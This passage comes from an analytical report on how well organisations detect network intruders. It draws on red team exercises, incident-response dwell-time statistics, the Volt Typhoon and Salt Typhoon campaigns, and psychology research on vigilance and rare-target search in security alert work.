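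This exercise also ended with 13 provocations, and the organisation reacted to most of them, in several cases automatically. When the team tried to send out a gigabyte of data, a filter probably blocked the first attempt, but the team succeeded after dividing the data into smaller pieces. Defenders blocked the connection and removed the team from the machine hours later, when a real thief would already have had the files. The defenders did better with the simulated ransomware, because two employees reported it and the defenders then identified every machine that had run it.

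In the least flattering result, the red team created a new account with the highest privileges. The organisation had an alert for this, and an inventory of its defences would have listed the alert as working, but someone had switched it off. After staff turned it back on, the team repeated the action and the defenders saw it on their screens.

### What a warning changes

The same defenders repeatedly found the red team in the part of the network where CISA had pointed out a weakness, but mostly missed it elsewhere. This suggests that general monitoring is a very different task from searching after a specific warning. After a warning, defenders know where to look, and they have a reason to investigate small oddities because an intruder may really be there.

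The second effect could matter a lot, as the base-rate example shows. In that example, about one alert in 100 was real. Suppose a warning lets the defenders concentrate on one group of servers that produces 10,000 of the million daily events, including all ten hostile ones. With the same detector, about half of the alerts would then be real. The defenders would have time to investigate every alert, and they would be much less likely to dismiss one as a false alarm.

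The warning only partly explains the defenders' success. They also had useful traffic records for the part of the network they searched, whereas on the Windows side they lacked the tools to recognise misused accounts. Nor does a warning guarantee a good search. The federal agency learned about its vulnerable server early in the exercise, but it responded by installing a patch, and was slow to do so.

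The red team reported how it had got in, which a state hacking unit would never do. Real victims usually depend on a warning from someone else, as Littleton did when the FBI called. A well-informed government can help many organisations defend themselves this way, but only if someone has already noticed the attacker, either at another victim or by spying on the attackers. Warnings therefore still depend on monitoring, though not always by the organisation being warned.

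### The Pentagon's longer record

Three exercises are too few to show whether defenders are improving, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has a much longer record. Since fiscal year 2003, it has assessed military networks during major exercises under a programme required by Congress. Red teams attack the networks while commanders try to carry out their missions, and each command receives a classified report. The public summaries contain few numbers but describe a fairly consistent pattern.

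By fiscal 2018, red teams from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) were finding military networks harder to break into, according to *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019). But the office estimated that defenses were not improving faster than the abilities of potential adversaries. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the abilities of its own red teams and those of hostile states. So even when defenders did better against the red teams, they may have been losing ground to the attackers the teams were meant to imitate.

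The clearest results come from fiscal 2023, when DOT&E assessed nine of the military's major commands and four of its services. That year's edition of *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that most had effective perimeter defences. Several had also become faster at detecting and responding to attacks, and defenders stopped the red team before it reached its objectives more often than in earlier years. However, red teams that got past the perimeter generally succeeded, and DOT&E added that a persistent attacker is very likely to get through any perimeter eventually.

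The military's defenders did best before attackers entered the network, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the intruder's dilemma. A likely explanation is that a barrier at the perimeter works by itself, but a trace inside the network is useful only if someone recognises it and acts quickly enough.

Some evidence suggests that better defenders make better use of those traces. DOT&E found that local defender teams with more resources and training tended to be more capable. The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, based on 49 assessments, recommended combining well-trained defenders with "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting everything already inside. DOT&E thought even a partial version could help. Zero trust is mostly a set of barriers inside the perimeter, so this recommendation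 doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from trained defenders and how much from the barriers.

Commands almost always did better when the office assessed them again, although some of the gain may come from learning how the testers behave. The federal agency's defenders had become good at catching familiar red teams, but this helped them very little against CISA's.

The latest results, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), cover more than 70 events. Navy crews reported more incidents when red teams attacked their ships. The office credits an onboard team of cyber defenders and the prepared responses they hand out before each assessment. It also saw measurable improvements at the command responsible for nuclear forces, particularly in combining data from sensors on several networks. Both findings are evidence that preparation helps people notice attacks. But a crew that reports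 an attack hasn't necessarily stopped it, and these crews had received instructions shortly beforehand. They might be less attentive eight months into an uneventful deployment.

The office also found that commands had problems responding to incidents after they were noticed, including reporting them, sharing intelligence and sending specialist teams where they were needed. It found that incidents on ships were poorly reported too, even as the number of reports rose. In nine physical security tests, teams found weaknesses at multiple military sites that would let an intruder in the building attack its networks. Monitoring only outside connections would miss the first part of such an attack.

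These public summaries may become less informative. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how thoroughly DOT&E could oversee weapons programmes. The audit concerns weapons, but DOT&E also runs the network assessments.

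### Banks and live competitions

Banks should be among the best-prepared civilian defenders, since they have money, strict regulators and constant experience of crime. In Britain, regulators test the most important banks through the CBEST programme. Testers attack each firm's live systems, imitating attackers that intelligence specialists consider plausible for that firm, most often states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this with the United States, where regulators encourage banks to talk through a hypothetical attack.

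The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 of these tests. The testers succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per firm. This figure is hard to interpret because it excludes failed attempts and because a tactic can succeed even if the defenders notice it. The report's description of the weaknesses that testers exploited is more useful. Some firms had poorly tuned alerts and were slow to see the early stages of an attack. Others didn't inspect network traffic closely enough to recognise an attacker who imitated ordinary activity.

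The firms assessed themselves more favourably, rating their ability to collect and use information about threats above target in every area. Most scored highest on day-to-day intelligence work, which includes detecting and analysing threats. These ratings could be accurate, because knowing about attackers in general is a different skill from spotting one in your own network. But they show why a firm's own account of its readiness is poor evidence that it would catch a capable attacker.

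Carl Hunt, a director at the consultancy Beyond Blue, said in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* that weaknesses in access control, network segmentation and staff training had lasted for many years. He thought many financial firms still could not detect and respond to attacks, and blamed badly tuned detection rules and the attackers' skill at hiding. He also called the tests limited assessments of a single point in time. Hunt's firm sells advice on resilience, but the regulators' own findings support much of what he says.

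Locked Shields, the annual exercise run by CCDCOE, puts defenders in nearly the opposite position. National teams protect the networks of a fictional country while a red team attacks them all over a couple of days. The defenders know when the attack will come and do nothing else while it lasts, so they are as vigilant as people are likely to be. Because every team faces a similar attack on a similar network, the organisers can compare them fairly. But teams are only ranked against each other, so one can win even if the attackers got into its network many times. The ranking therefore can't show whether the best team would beat a capable attacker who had months to prepare and could choose the day.

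### How much an exercise can prove

Several features of these exercises make the attackers weaker than real ones. Red teams work within rules and deadlines, and CISA's team ran out of time at both sensitive servers in 2022. The team left the logs intact at the federal agency so that defenders could reconstruct what it had done, whereas a real intruder might have deleted them. Military exercises often last only a week or two. DOT&E says its red teams are short of staff and have lost many of their most experienced people. To better imitate patient attackers, it now runs longer campaigns in which one team explores a network in advance and hands its access to the team that attacks during the exercise. It ran six of these campaigns in fiscal 2025.

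Other features of these exercises help the attackers. Trusted agents told CISA's team which parts of the network held the most sensitive systems, and later removed the defenders from the exercise. A red team also loses little if someone notices it. A state unit could lose tools and access that took years to build, so it might move more slowly or leave some targets alone.

Defenders also behave differently in exercises than they would in a war. An organisation at peace won't shut down hundreds of systems to remove a red team that will be gone in a month, but it might do so in a war, as Ukraine did when it switched off its state registers. Exercises may therefore underestimate how much defenders would contain if they were willing to accept the disruption. But exercises can also exaggerate readiness when the attacks are too mild. According to the fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment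 Program*, defenders who never train under realistic conditions gain false confidence and will not detect attacks quickly.

Selective publication is another bias, and it probably makes defenders look worse in these three cases than they usually are. CISA publishes exercises to teach lessons, and an exercise offers fewer lessons if the defenders catch the red team in the first week. However, CISA says in its 2024 account that its red teams gain access to the central Windows login system in most exercises and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. That remark also covers unpublished exercises, so selective publication is unlikely to explain all of the poor results.

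Also, only two of the exercises, those at the operator in 2022 and the federal agency, tested whether defenders could catch and remove the team without help. The operator in the 2024 account was warned almost as soon as the team broke in, so we don't know what its defenders would have found alone. Even if half of all such organisations would have succeeded without help, two tests would both end in failure a quarter of the time.

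Red team victories are more informative than defeats. If a team with deadlines and rules can stay in a network for five months, a state attacker with neither could probably do the same. If defenders stop a red team, a better attacker might still get through. But a victory is good evidence only if it didn't depend on help that a real attacker would lack. The two cleanest cases meet this condition fairly well, because the teams broke in by themselves and the defenders were free to respond.

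Both organisations had serious gaps in their monitoring, though. The operator's sensors missed most of what the team did, and the federal agency's staff didn't always read their alerts. Neither case shows how a capable attacker would fare against defenders who have good sensors, read every alert and respond quickly. The agency was much closer to that standard after three months of working with the red team, and a second, unannounced attack with new methods would have been a far better test than the first.

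## What intrusion statistics show and hide

Red team exercises are well documented but rare. Incident-response firms, which organisations hire to investigate break-ins and remove intruders, handle hundreds of real intrusions a year, and some publish statistics from their cases.

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, part of Google. The 2026 edition of its annual report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. An attack enters this data only if it got far enough to need investigating, someone noticed it, and the victim hired Mandiant. The firm also sells some of what it recommends, including red team exercises, so it benefits if the figures worry readers.

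### Who finds intruders, and how fast

The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to cases of espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers, each with a median of 122 days. The IT workers become insiders by getting jobs at companies under false identities. Several went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

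Mandiant also reports that intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor installed on network equipment, stayed for an average of 393 days. This average can't be compared with the medians, because one very long case can pull up an average. For example, three intrusions of 100, 150 and 929 days would have an average of 393 days but a median of 150. Still, an average of 393 days means at least one of these intruders stayed for more than a year.

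Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, down from 43%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. The victims' share may have risen because defenders became better at noticing intruders, but it would also rise if outsiders passed on fewer warnings.

Help Net Security also reports that intrusions lasted about nine days when victims found them internally and 25 days when an outsider told them. An outsider can only alert a victim to an intrusion the victim has not yet found, so the second group includes more of the slow cases. The difference therefore does not show that in-house monitoring is nearly three times as fast.

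### Why dwell times fell

Dwell times are far shorter than a decade ago. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's medians for 2015 and for 2023 onwards. *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand* (Hurley, 2022) gives the figures for 2020 and 2021, and ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) gives the one for 2022.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) |
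|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall in dwell time, but attackers can shorten it too. If a criminal locks a company's files after five days and demands payment, the dwell time is five days, even if nobody at the company was watching. Hurley pointed out that the decline up to 2021 suggested attackers as well as defenders were working faster.

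Attackers other than ransomware gangs also announce themselves. The attacker told the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, but ransomware made up only 13% of its investigations, so these cases account for about six percentage points of the 14% in which the attacker told the victim. Most of the rest presumably came from thieves who took data without locking anything and then threatened to publish it.

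The median also depends on the mix of attackers. It falls when hurried criminals make up more of the sample, even if no defender has improved. In 2025 the mix moved the other way, as espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant tracked in its cases and financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The median's increase from 11 days to 14 is therefore poor evidence that defenders got worse.

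When criminals break in and pass the access to a second group, the median time between entry and hand-off has also fallen, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later.

No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, but defenders usually have longer because the second group still has to use its access. In one 2025 case described by Help Net Security, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. That group then destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

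The change makes small alerts more important, since a minor infection may already include the tools for a major one. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a second intrusion. That is sensible for any single alert, but a team that can investigate only a tenth of its alerts can't treat them all as urgent. The advice therefore mainly helps teams that have already cut their false alarms.

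### How a change of sample can halve the figure

The British security company Sophos publishes a second set of statistics in *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, with a median dwell time of three days. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases. Spies presumably take less interest in them than in large companies or government agencies, which would explain much of the difference from Mandiant's 14 days.

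Some of Sophos's cases come from clients whose networks it already monitors, and others from organisations that call for help in an emergency. In the 2026 report, the median was two days for monitored clients and five for emergency calls.

The mix of emergency cases and monitored clients can change the overall median by itself. According to IT-Online, the overall median dwell time fell from four days to two in 2024, largely because Sophos had added monitored clients to the data. The median for emergency cases alone was seven days that year. Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) describes the data from the previous four years as coming only from emergency calls. If the four-day figure came from that data, the median for emergency cases rose from four days to seven while the published median halved.

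Sophos sees the gap between its two kinds of client as evidence for the value of constant monitoring, which it sells. The 2024 figures give this some support:

| Type of attack, 2024 | Emergency calls | Monitored clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 4 days | 3 days |
| Other attacks | 11.5 days | 1 day |

Ransomware attackers need a few days to prepare and then reveal themselves, so monitoring makes little difference to how long completed attacks last. Monitoring seems to matter much more for intruders who stay hidden. As Sophos points out, a thief with valid passwords who copies data over ordinary channels might go unnoticed until they contact the victim, if they ever do.

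But monitoring also changes which incidents become cases. An organisation without it calls for help when something has gone badly wrong, whereas a monitored client's case may start with one odd login. Ransomware made up 65% of emergency cases in 2024 and 29% of cases at monitored clients. Suppose both groups had 65 ransomware attacks and 35 other incidents, and monitoring revealed another 124 small intrusions at the monitored clients. Ransomware's share there would fall to 29% even if monitoring had prevented no ransomware attacks.

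Monitoring probably has some benefit, because Sophos's analysts disconnect infected machines from the network when clients allow it, and some of those small intrusions would have become ransomware. A better measure would be harmful attacks per thousand companies, comparing monitored companies with unmonitored ones of similar size and industry.

Sophos's data also shows that a short dwell time may not prevent data theft. When attackers stole data, they typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected it. A defender who notices an intruder on the fourth day has done well compared with Mandiant's figures but may already have lost the data.

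Attackers also seem to prefer to act when fewer people are at work. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Five ten-hour working days leave about 70% of the week outside business hours, so attackers who ignored the clock would launch about 70% of their ransomware then. A team that watches only during business hours will miss the start of most ransomware attacks.

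### One hundred attempts

None of these figures measures how often attackers or defenders succeed. Attacks that fail at the perimeter rarely lead to an investigation, and intrusions that nobody finds have no recorded dwell time.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts against a group of organisations. Defences block 60, the victims discover 30 intrusions, and the other ten are never discovered. An incident-response firm investigates the 30 known intrusions and ranks them from shortest to longest dwell time. The tenth and eleventh lasted seven days, the fifteenth and sixteenth 14 days, and the twentieth and twenty-first 30 days. The firm publishes a median dwell time of 14 days.

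This median doesn't show that the defences blocked 60% of attempts, or that a quarter of the intruders who got in were never found. The firm would publish the same figure if the defences had blocked 70 attempts and missed nobody, or blocked none and missed 70 intruders. If the ten hidden intruders could be counted, and their dwell times were longer than all the others, the median for everyone who got in would be 30 days.

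The share of victims who found the intruder themselves has the same problem. With Mandiant's percentages, victims would have found about 16 of the 30 known intrusions, or 52%. But 40 intruders got in, so the victims' own monitoring would have caught only about 16 of 40, or 40%.

The published median can even move in the wrong direction:

| What changes | Blocked | Found | Never found | Published median |
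|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 10 | 14 days |
| Defenders also find the ten hidden intruders, after a long time | 60 | 40 | 0 | 30 days |
| Better barriers keep out the ten intruders who were caught fastest | 70 | 20 | 10 | 30 days |
| Defenders stop finding the ten slowest cases | 60 | 20 | 20 | 7 days |

Median dwell time doubles in the second and third rows even though security improves, and it halves in the last row even though twice as many intruders escape for good. A government that judged its agencies by median dwell time would therefore reward the outcome in the last row, which is the worst of the four.

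The sample can also make defenders look worse than they are. A well-run security team that catches an intruder within an hour may handle the intrusion without calling Mandiant. If ten more intrusions in the example had ended this way, the victims would have found 26 of 50 intruders themselves instead of 16 of 40, but the published median would still be 14 days. CERT-UA's counts also include only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

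The median also doesn't measure what the intruders achieved. In some of the 30 known cases, they would have taken everything they wanted on the first day, while in others they would have taken nothing in a month.

### Volt Typhoon's five years

State hacking groups provide the clearest examples of intrusions that stay out of the statistics for years. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, reported signs that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, which would mean those intrusions began by early 2019. While the intruders were still inside, Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 24 days in 2020 to ten in 2023.

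Such long stays are hard to explain as luck. If every spy faced the same daily risk of discovery, a median of 122 days would imply a risk of about 0.6% a day. About one spy in eight would last a year, but only about one in 30,000 would last five. Volt Typhoon has only hundreds of known victims, so several five-year stays suggest that some of its intruders faced almost no risk. The earlier model of unwatched paths predicts this pattern.

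The group took care to look ordinary. It relied on real accounts and on tools already present on the victims' machines, and it removed selected log entries. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off alerts. Once it had the accounts it wanted, it did very little except explore and check that its access still worked.

It also kept its stolen passwords current. At one organisation, it probably copied the account database from three central login servers over four years. Routine password changes do little against an intruder who can return and steal the new passwords, which limits the practical value of the scheduled resets recommended by analysis of the FlipIt game.

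The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, because its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have reached another. The agencies noted that some victims were small organisations with limited security. The group's long stays therefore show what a patient attacker can do, but they are weaker evidence of how defenders with ample resources would fare.

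Discovery hasn't stopped the group. In early 2024, American authorities disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. The group then relied more on a method that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen call Silent Train. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the hackers route their traffic through a chain of hijacked devices for about four hours on average before taking it apart, and that they can build a new chain in under two minutes.

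This undermines the part of Hutchins and colleagues' 2011 case for defenders that relied on attackers reusing their servers. A list of Volt Typhoon's IP addresses may be out of date before anyone can use it. Defenders can still learn how the group behaves inside a network. That behaviour is harder for the group to change than its addresses, but also harder for defenders to recognise.

Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications, water, energy and defence organisations. Michael Horka, who led the research, warned that its observations were not "a complete census" of the group's activity.

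### Salt Typhoon and the cable at T-Mobile

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone and internet companies to collect call records and intelligence on senior American officials. The NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), published with agencies from 12 other countries, describes a campaign that dates back to at least 2021 and partly overlaps with the group's known activity. The hackers mainly targeted routers, including the large ones that carry traffic across a provider's network, and altered them to keep their access.

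The campaign didn't require exceptional tools. The agencies had seen the hackers exploit only publicly known flaws, so patches or other basic precautions could have closed many of the entry points. They also called the hackers' ways of getting in a "critical information gap", so even the official account of the campaign is incomplete. Some of the hackers' methods made their activity appear in logs to come from inside the network.

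The victims were large companies with money to spend on security, but they weren't necessarily prepared. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the American government was warned in 2022 that weaknesses in the country's telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. The FBI has put the number of affected American companies at 200 or more, it-daily reports.

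T-Mobile did much better than its competitors. In 2024 its engineers noticed unauthorised users running commands on its routers, apparently to map the network. They removed the intruders before they could go deeper or reach customer data, the company's security chief, Jeff Simon, told Insurance Journal (2024). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds that the team had been searching for suspicious activity for months before Simon and three colleagues went to a data centre and cut the compromised system's cable. The same campaign compromised AT&T, Verizon and hundreds of other companies.

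This is one of the best cases for vigilance in the public record. The company's own staff noticed a capable attacker inside its network, and their response apparently kept the attacker from the data. They managed this on routers, where most organisations have very little visibility.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the T-Mobile case. The account comes mainly from the company itself. Its engineers recognised some of the commands because others had already linked them to Salt Typhoon. According to it-daily, the hackers came in through another telecommunications company's router. They may have been exploring where that connection led, and nobody outside the group knows how hard they would have tried to return.

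### What survives the biases

The gap in dwell time between ordinary criminals and patient adversaries is too large for these biases to explain. Intrusions missing from the data because nobody found them probably belong mostly to attackers who value staying hidden, so adding them would widen the gap. The gap also isn't only a result of ransomware gangs announcing themselves. Sophos's emergency cases without ransomware had a median dwell time of six days in the 2026 report, against 122 for Mandiant's espionage cases. The comparison is rough because the two firms have different clients, but that is unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference.

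The two kinds of attacker also exploit flaws at different times. Google's researchers estimate that in 2025 attackers began exploiting new flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. In the 52 Sophos cases where investigators could identify the flaw, the median patch or warning was already 322 days old. The first figure counts flaws by their earliest known use, while the second counts victims, most of whom are attacked long after a flaw is first exploited. Prompt patching would have protected most of those 52 organisations, but it can't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw before the patch is released. Salt Typhoon's success with old flaws shows that capable attackers often don't need new ones.

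The other finding that holds up is that defenders miss intruders most where no sensors run. Mandiant, the NSA and its partners, and Lumen's researchers all describe state hackers working from routers and similar devices, most of which can't run endpoint detection. Mandiant also points to hypervisors, the software that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones. An intruder who controls a hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's entire disk without touching the machine, so security software inside it has nothing to record. Smaller organisations have simpler gaps. Sophos found unprotected machines in 29% of its cases, and some firewalls kept logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours.

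This pattern may look stronger than it is, because investigators who expect to find intruders on routers will look for them there. An intruder who had found a way to fool the sensors on well-monitored computers might still be undiscovered, and so missing from every report. But T-Mobile's engineers caught Salt Typhoon by watching the kind of device where other companies missed it, which suggests that companies can eliminate at least some of these blind spots.

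The North Korean workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, the same as the spies, but they did not need to hide on a router or in a hypervisor. A sensor on a company laptop can record everything its user does, but that is of limited help when the user is an employee doing the job. Mandiant recommends looking for unusual account behaviour among staff and remote contractors. Proper identity checks before hiring could catch impostors earlier, without depending on them to do anything unusual.

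## Experiments on people who watch for rare threats

When an intruder behaves much like an ordinary employee, a person has to judge the activity that sensors record, and nearly all of it will be harmless. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. Their experiments measure attention more reliably than intrusion records do, because the experimenter knows how many targets there were.

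### The two-hour watch

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test about as monotonous as their job. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, published in 1948: accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and then more slowly. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people found it hard to keep their attention up for that long.

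Later studies mostly found the same early drop, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. Observers may get worse at seeing the signal, or they may still see it but become more reluctant to report it. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. If an observer's detections fall from 80% to 60% and false alarms fall too, the observer may only have become more cautious. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent experiments in which caution and brief lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than lost sensitivity did.

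The remedy depends on why watchers miss threats. Those who have become too cautious might improve if their employer rewarded them for reporting doubtful cases, whereas those who can no longer see the signal need a rest or a clearer signal. Hemmerich and colleagues note that conspicuous targets are easier to detect and that people tend to disengage from simple tasks that offer little reward. A skilled intruder makes both problems worse by looking ordinary and appearing rarely.

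The shape of the decline suggests rotating watchers every half hour or so. This evidence is only indirect, because the curve shows when performance drops but not how much a break restores it. Rotation also has a drawback in a security operations centre, because the next analyst doesn't know what the last one had only partly noticed.

### Why people miss rare targets

A security alert stays on the screen until someone deals with it, whereas a missed jump of Mackworth's pointer could not be seen again. In that respect, analysts are more like airport staff looking at X-ray images of bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this kind of search in 2005, using cluttered images somewhat like those at an airport. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers attributed this to people giving up each search sooner when they keep finding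 nothing, often before they would have found the target.

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses were slips of the finger. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people without this option missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Before their corrections, the second group had missed 27%. Many of them had evidently seen the tool just after answering that there wasn't one.

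Each group saw only about 200 rare targets, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. It suggests a simple remedy: let people take back a decision before it has any effect. An analyst who closes an alert too quickly could reopen it, as long as it is still visible. Haste is less likely to explain errors in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own participants took less than three seconds on average.

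Other experiments show that haste is only part of the explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect. Forcing people to slow down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people detect more of the rare ones, but the bursts also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes and found that they sometimes never looked at the target, and a chance to correct the answer can't help with those misses.

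Adding a second person might help. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random. If two people each independently miss 30% of such targets, both will miss only 9%. But people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets, much as Littlewood and Strigini's paired software versions failed on the same inputs. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on using two searchers as mixed. Attackers who take care to be hard to see probably gain the least from random lapses, so a second reader will probably help least against them.

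The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Analysts who catch common malware every day may therefore still miss an unusual attack.

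### Airport screeners and planted threats

In 2015, undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, ABC News reported. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*). The full results are classified, but John Roth, whose inspector general's office ran the tests, gave Congress a partial account in November. In *TSA* (2015), he said that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that the results were consistent across eight airports. Press reports had instead described red teams that set out to beat the system at dozens of airports. If Roth's description covers the same tests, the screeners missed items carried by people much less skilled than a capable attacker.

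But the tests don't isolate attention. Roth found failures in technology and procedures as well as human error, and some layers of security were missing. In one test reported by ABC News, a tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners who then searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The alarm worked and the staff responded, so the failure was in how well they searched.

Threat image projection, which airports already use, is one remedy that follows from the rare-target experiments. The system adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't judge how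 large or lasting the improvement is.

Laboratory studies support the idea that seeing threats more often helps people detect them. Wolfe and colleagues asked newly trained screeners to examine five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set and stayed better on the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the images. Adding 50 extra images raised detection of the real targets, whether half or all of the extra images contained planted targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Feedback helped, but in a later experiment planted targets helped without it. Planted targets seem to work mainly by making people expect targets more often.

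The benefit is narrow, though. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, detection of each letter improved in proportion to how often it had been planted, and there was little sign of improvement for a letter that was never planted. The planted images drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. A capable attacker can exploit this by choosing a method unlike the defenders' tests. The federal agency in CISA's exercise had similarly learned to catch its own red teams, then missed one that used different methods.

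Experiments therefore give some support to planted tests against familiar threats, but these tests need to be compared with other uses of the same effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted X-ray images also would not have helped the screeners who missed the device taped to the tester's back.

### Alarms in security operations centres

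In 2013 hackers broke into the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A $1.6 million malware detector that Target had installed a few months earlier raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security operations centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that this is not unusual, because most centres fear that an automatic response to a false alarm will disrupt the business. The unheeded alerts at the large Polish plant suggest that organisations continued to leave alarms unanswered after the Target breach.

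Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, while two disagreed. Twelve agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. Senior managers helped recruit the participants, so the sample isn't representative, but the interviews help explain what staff mean by a false alarm.

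Most of the alarms that security staff call false positives are "benign triggers", which correctly report something the organisation has decided to accept. For example, a detector might flag an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. A more accurate detector would still raise this alarm, because recognising that it can be ignored requires knowledge of the organisation. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false positives a significant issue, possibly because some of them do not count benign triggers as false.

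It also makes published figures hard to compare. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a report by Vectra AI, a security vendor, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said 83% were false. That would leave about 760 genuine alerts a day. But *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a team with 4,484 alerts a day would see a real attack roughly every two days, so many of the alerts Vectra's respondents counted as genuine were probably not attacks.

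A rate of 0.01% is 100 times lower than the 1% at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. Extrapolating that far is risky, especially since analysts can group alerts and look up their history. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect people to do better as real attacks become rarer, and the base-rate calculation shows that most of their alerts will be false.

False alarms take up analysts' time and may also make them slower to respond to real ones. The best evidence for this comes from hospitals, where between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid and intensive care nurses can face 350 alarms per bed per day. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites research showing that this "cry-wolf" effect measurably slows nurses' response to real events. In the ten-step model, cutting false alarms could therefore raise the response rate by both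 freeing analysts' time and restoring their trust in alarms. The hospital research is good evidence that false alarms do harm, but it did not test the effect of reducing them in a security operations centre.

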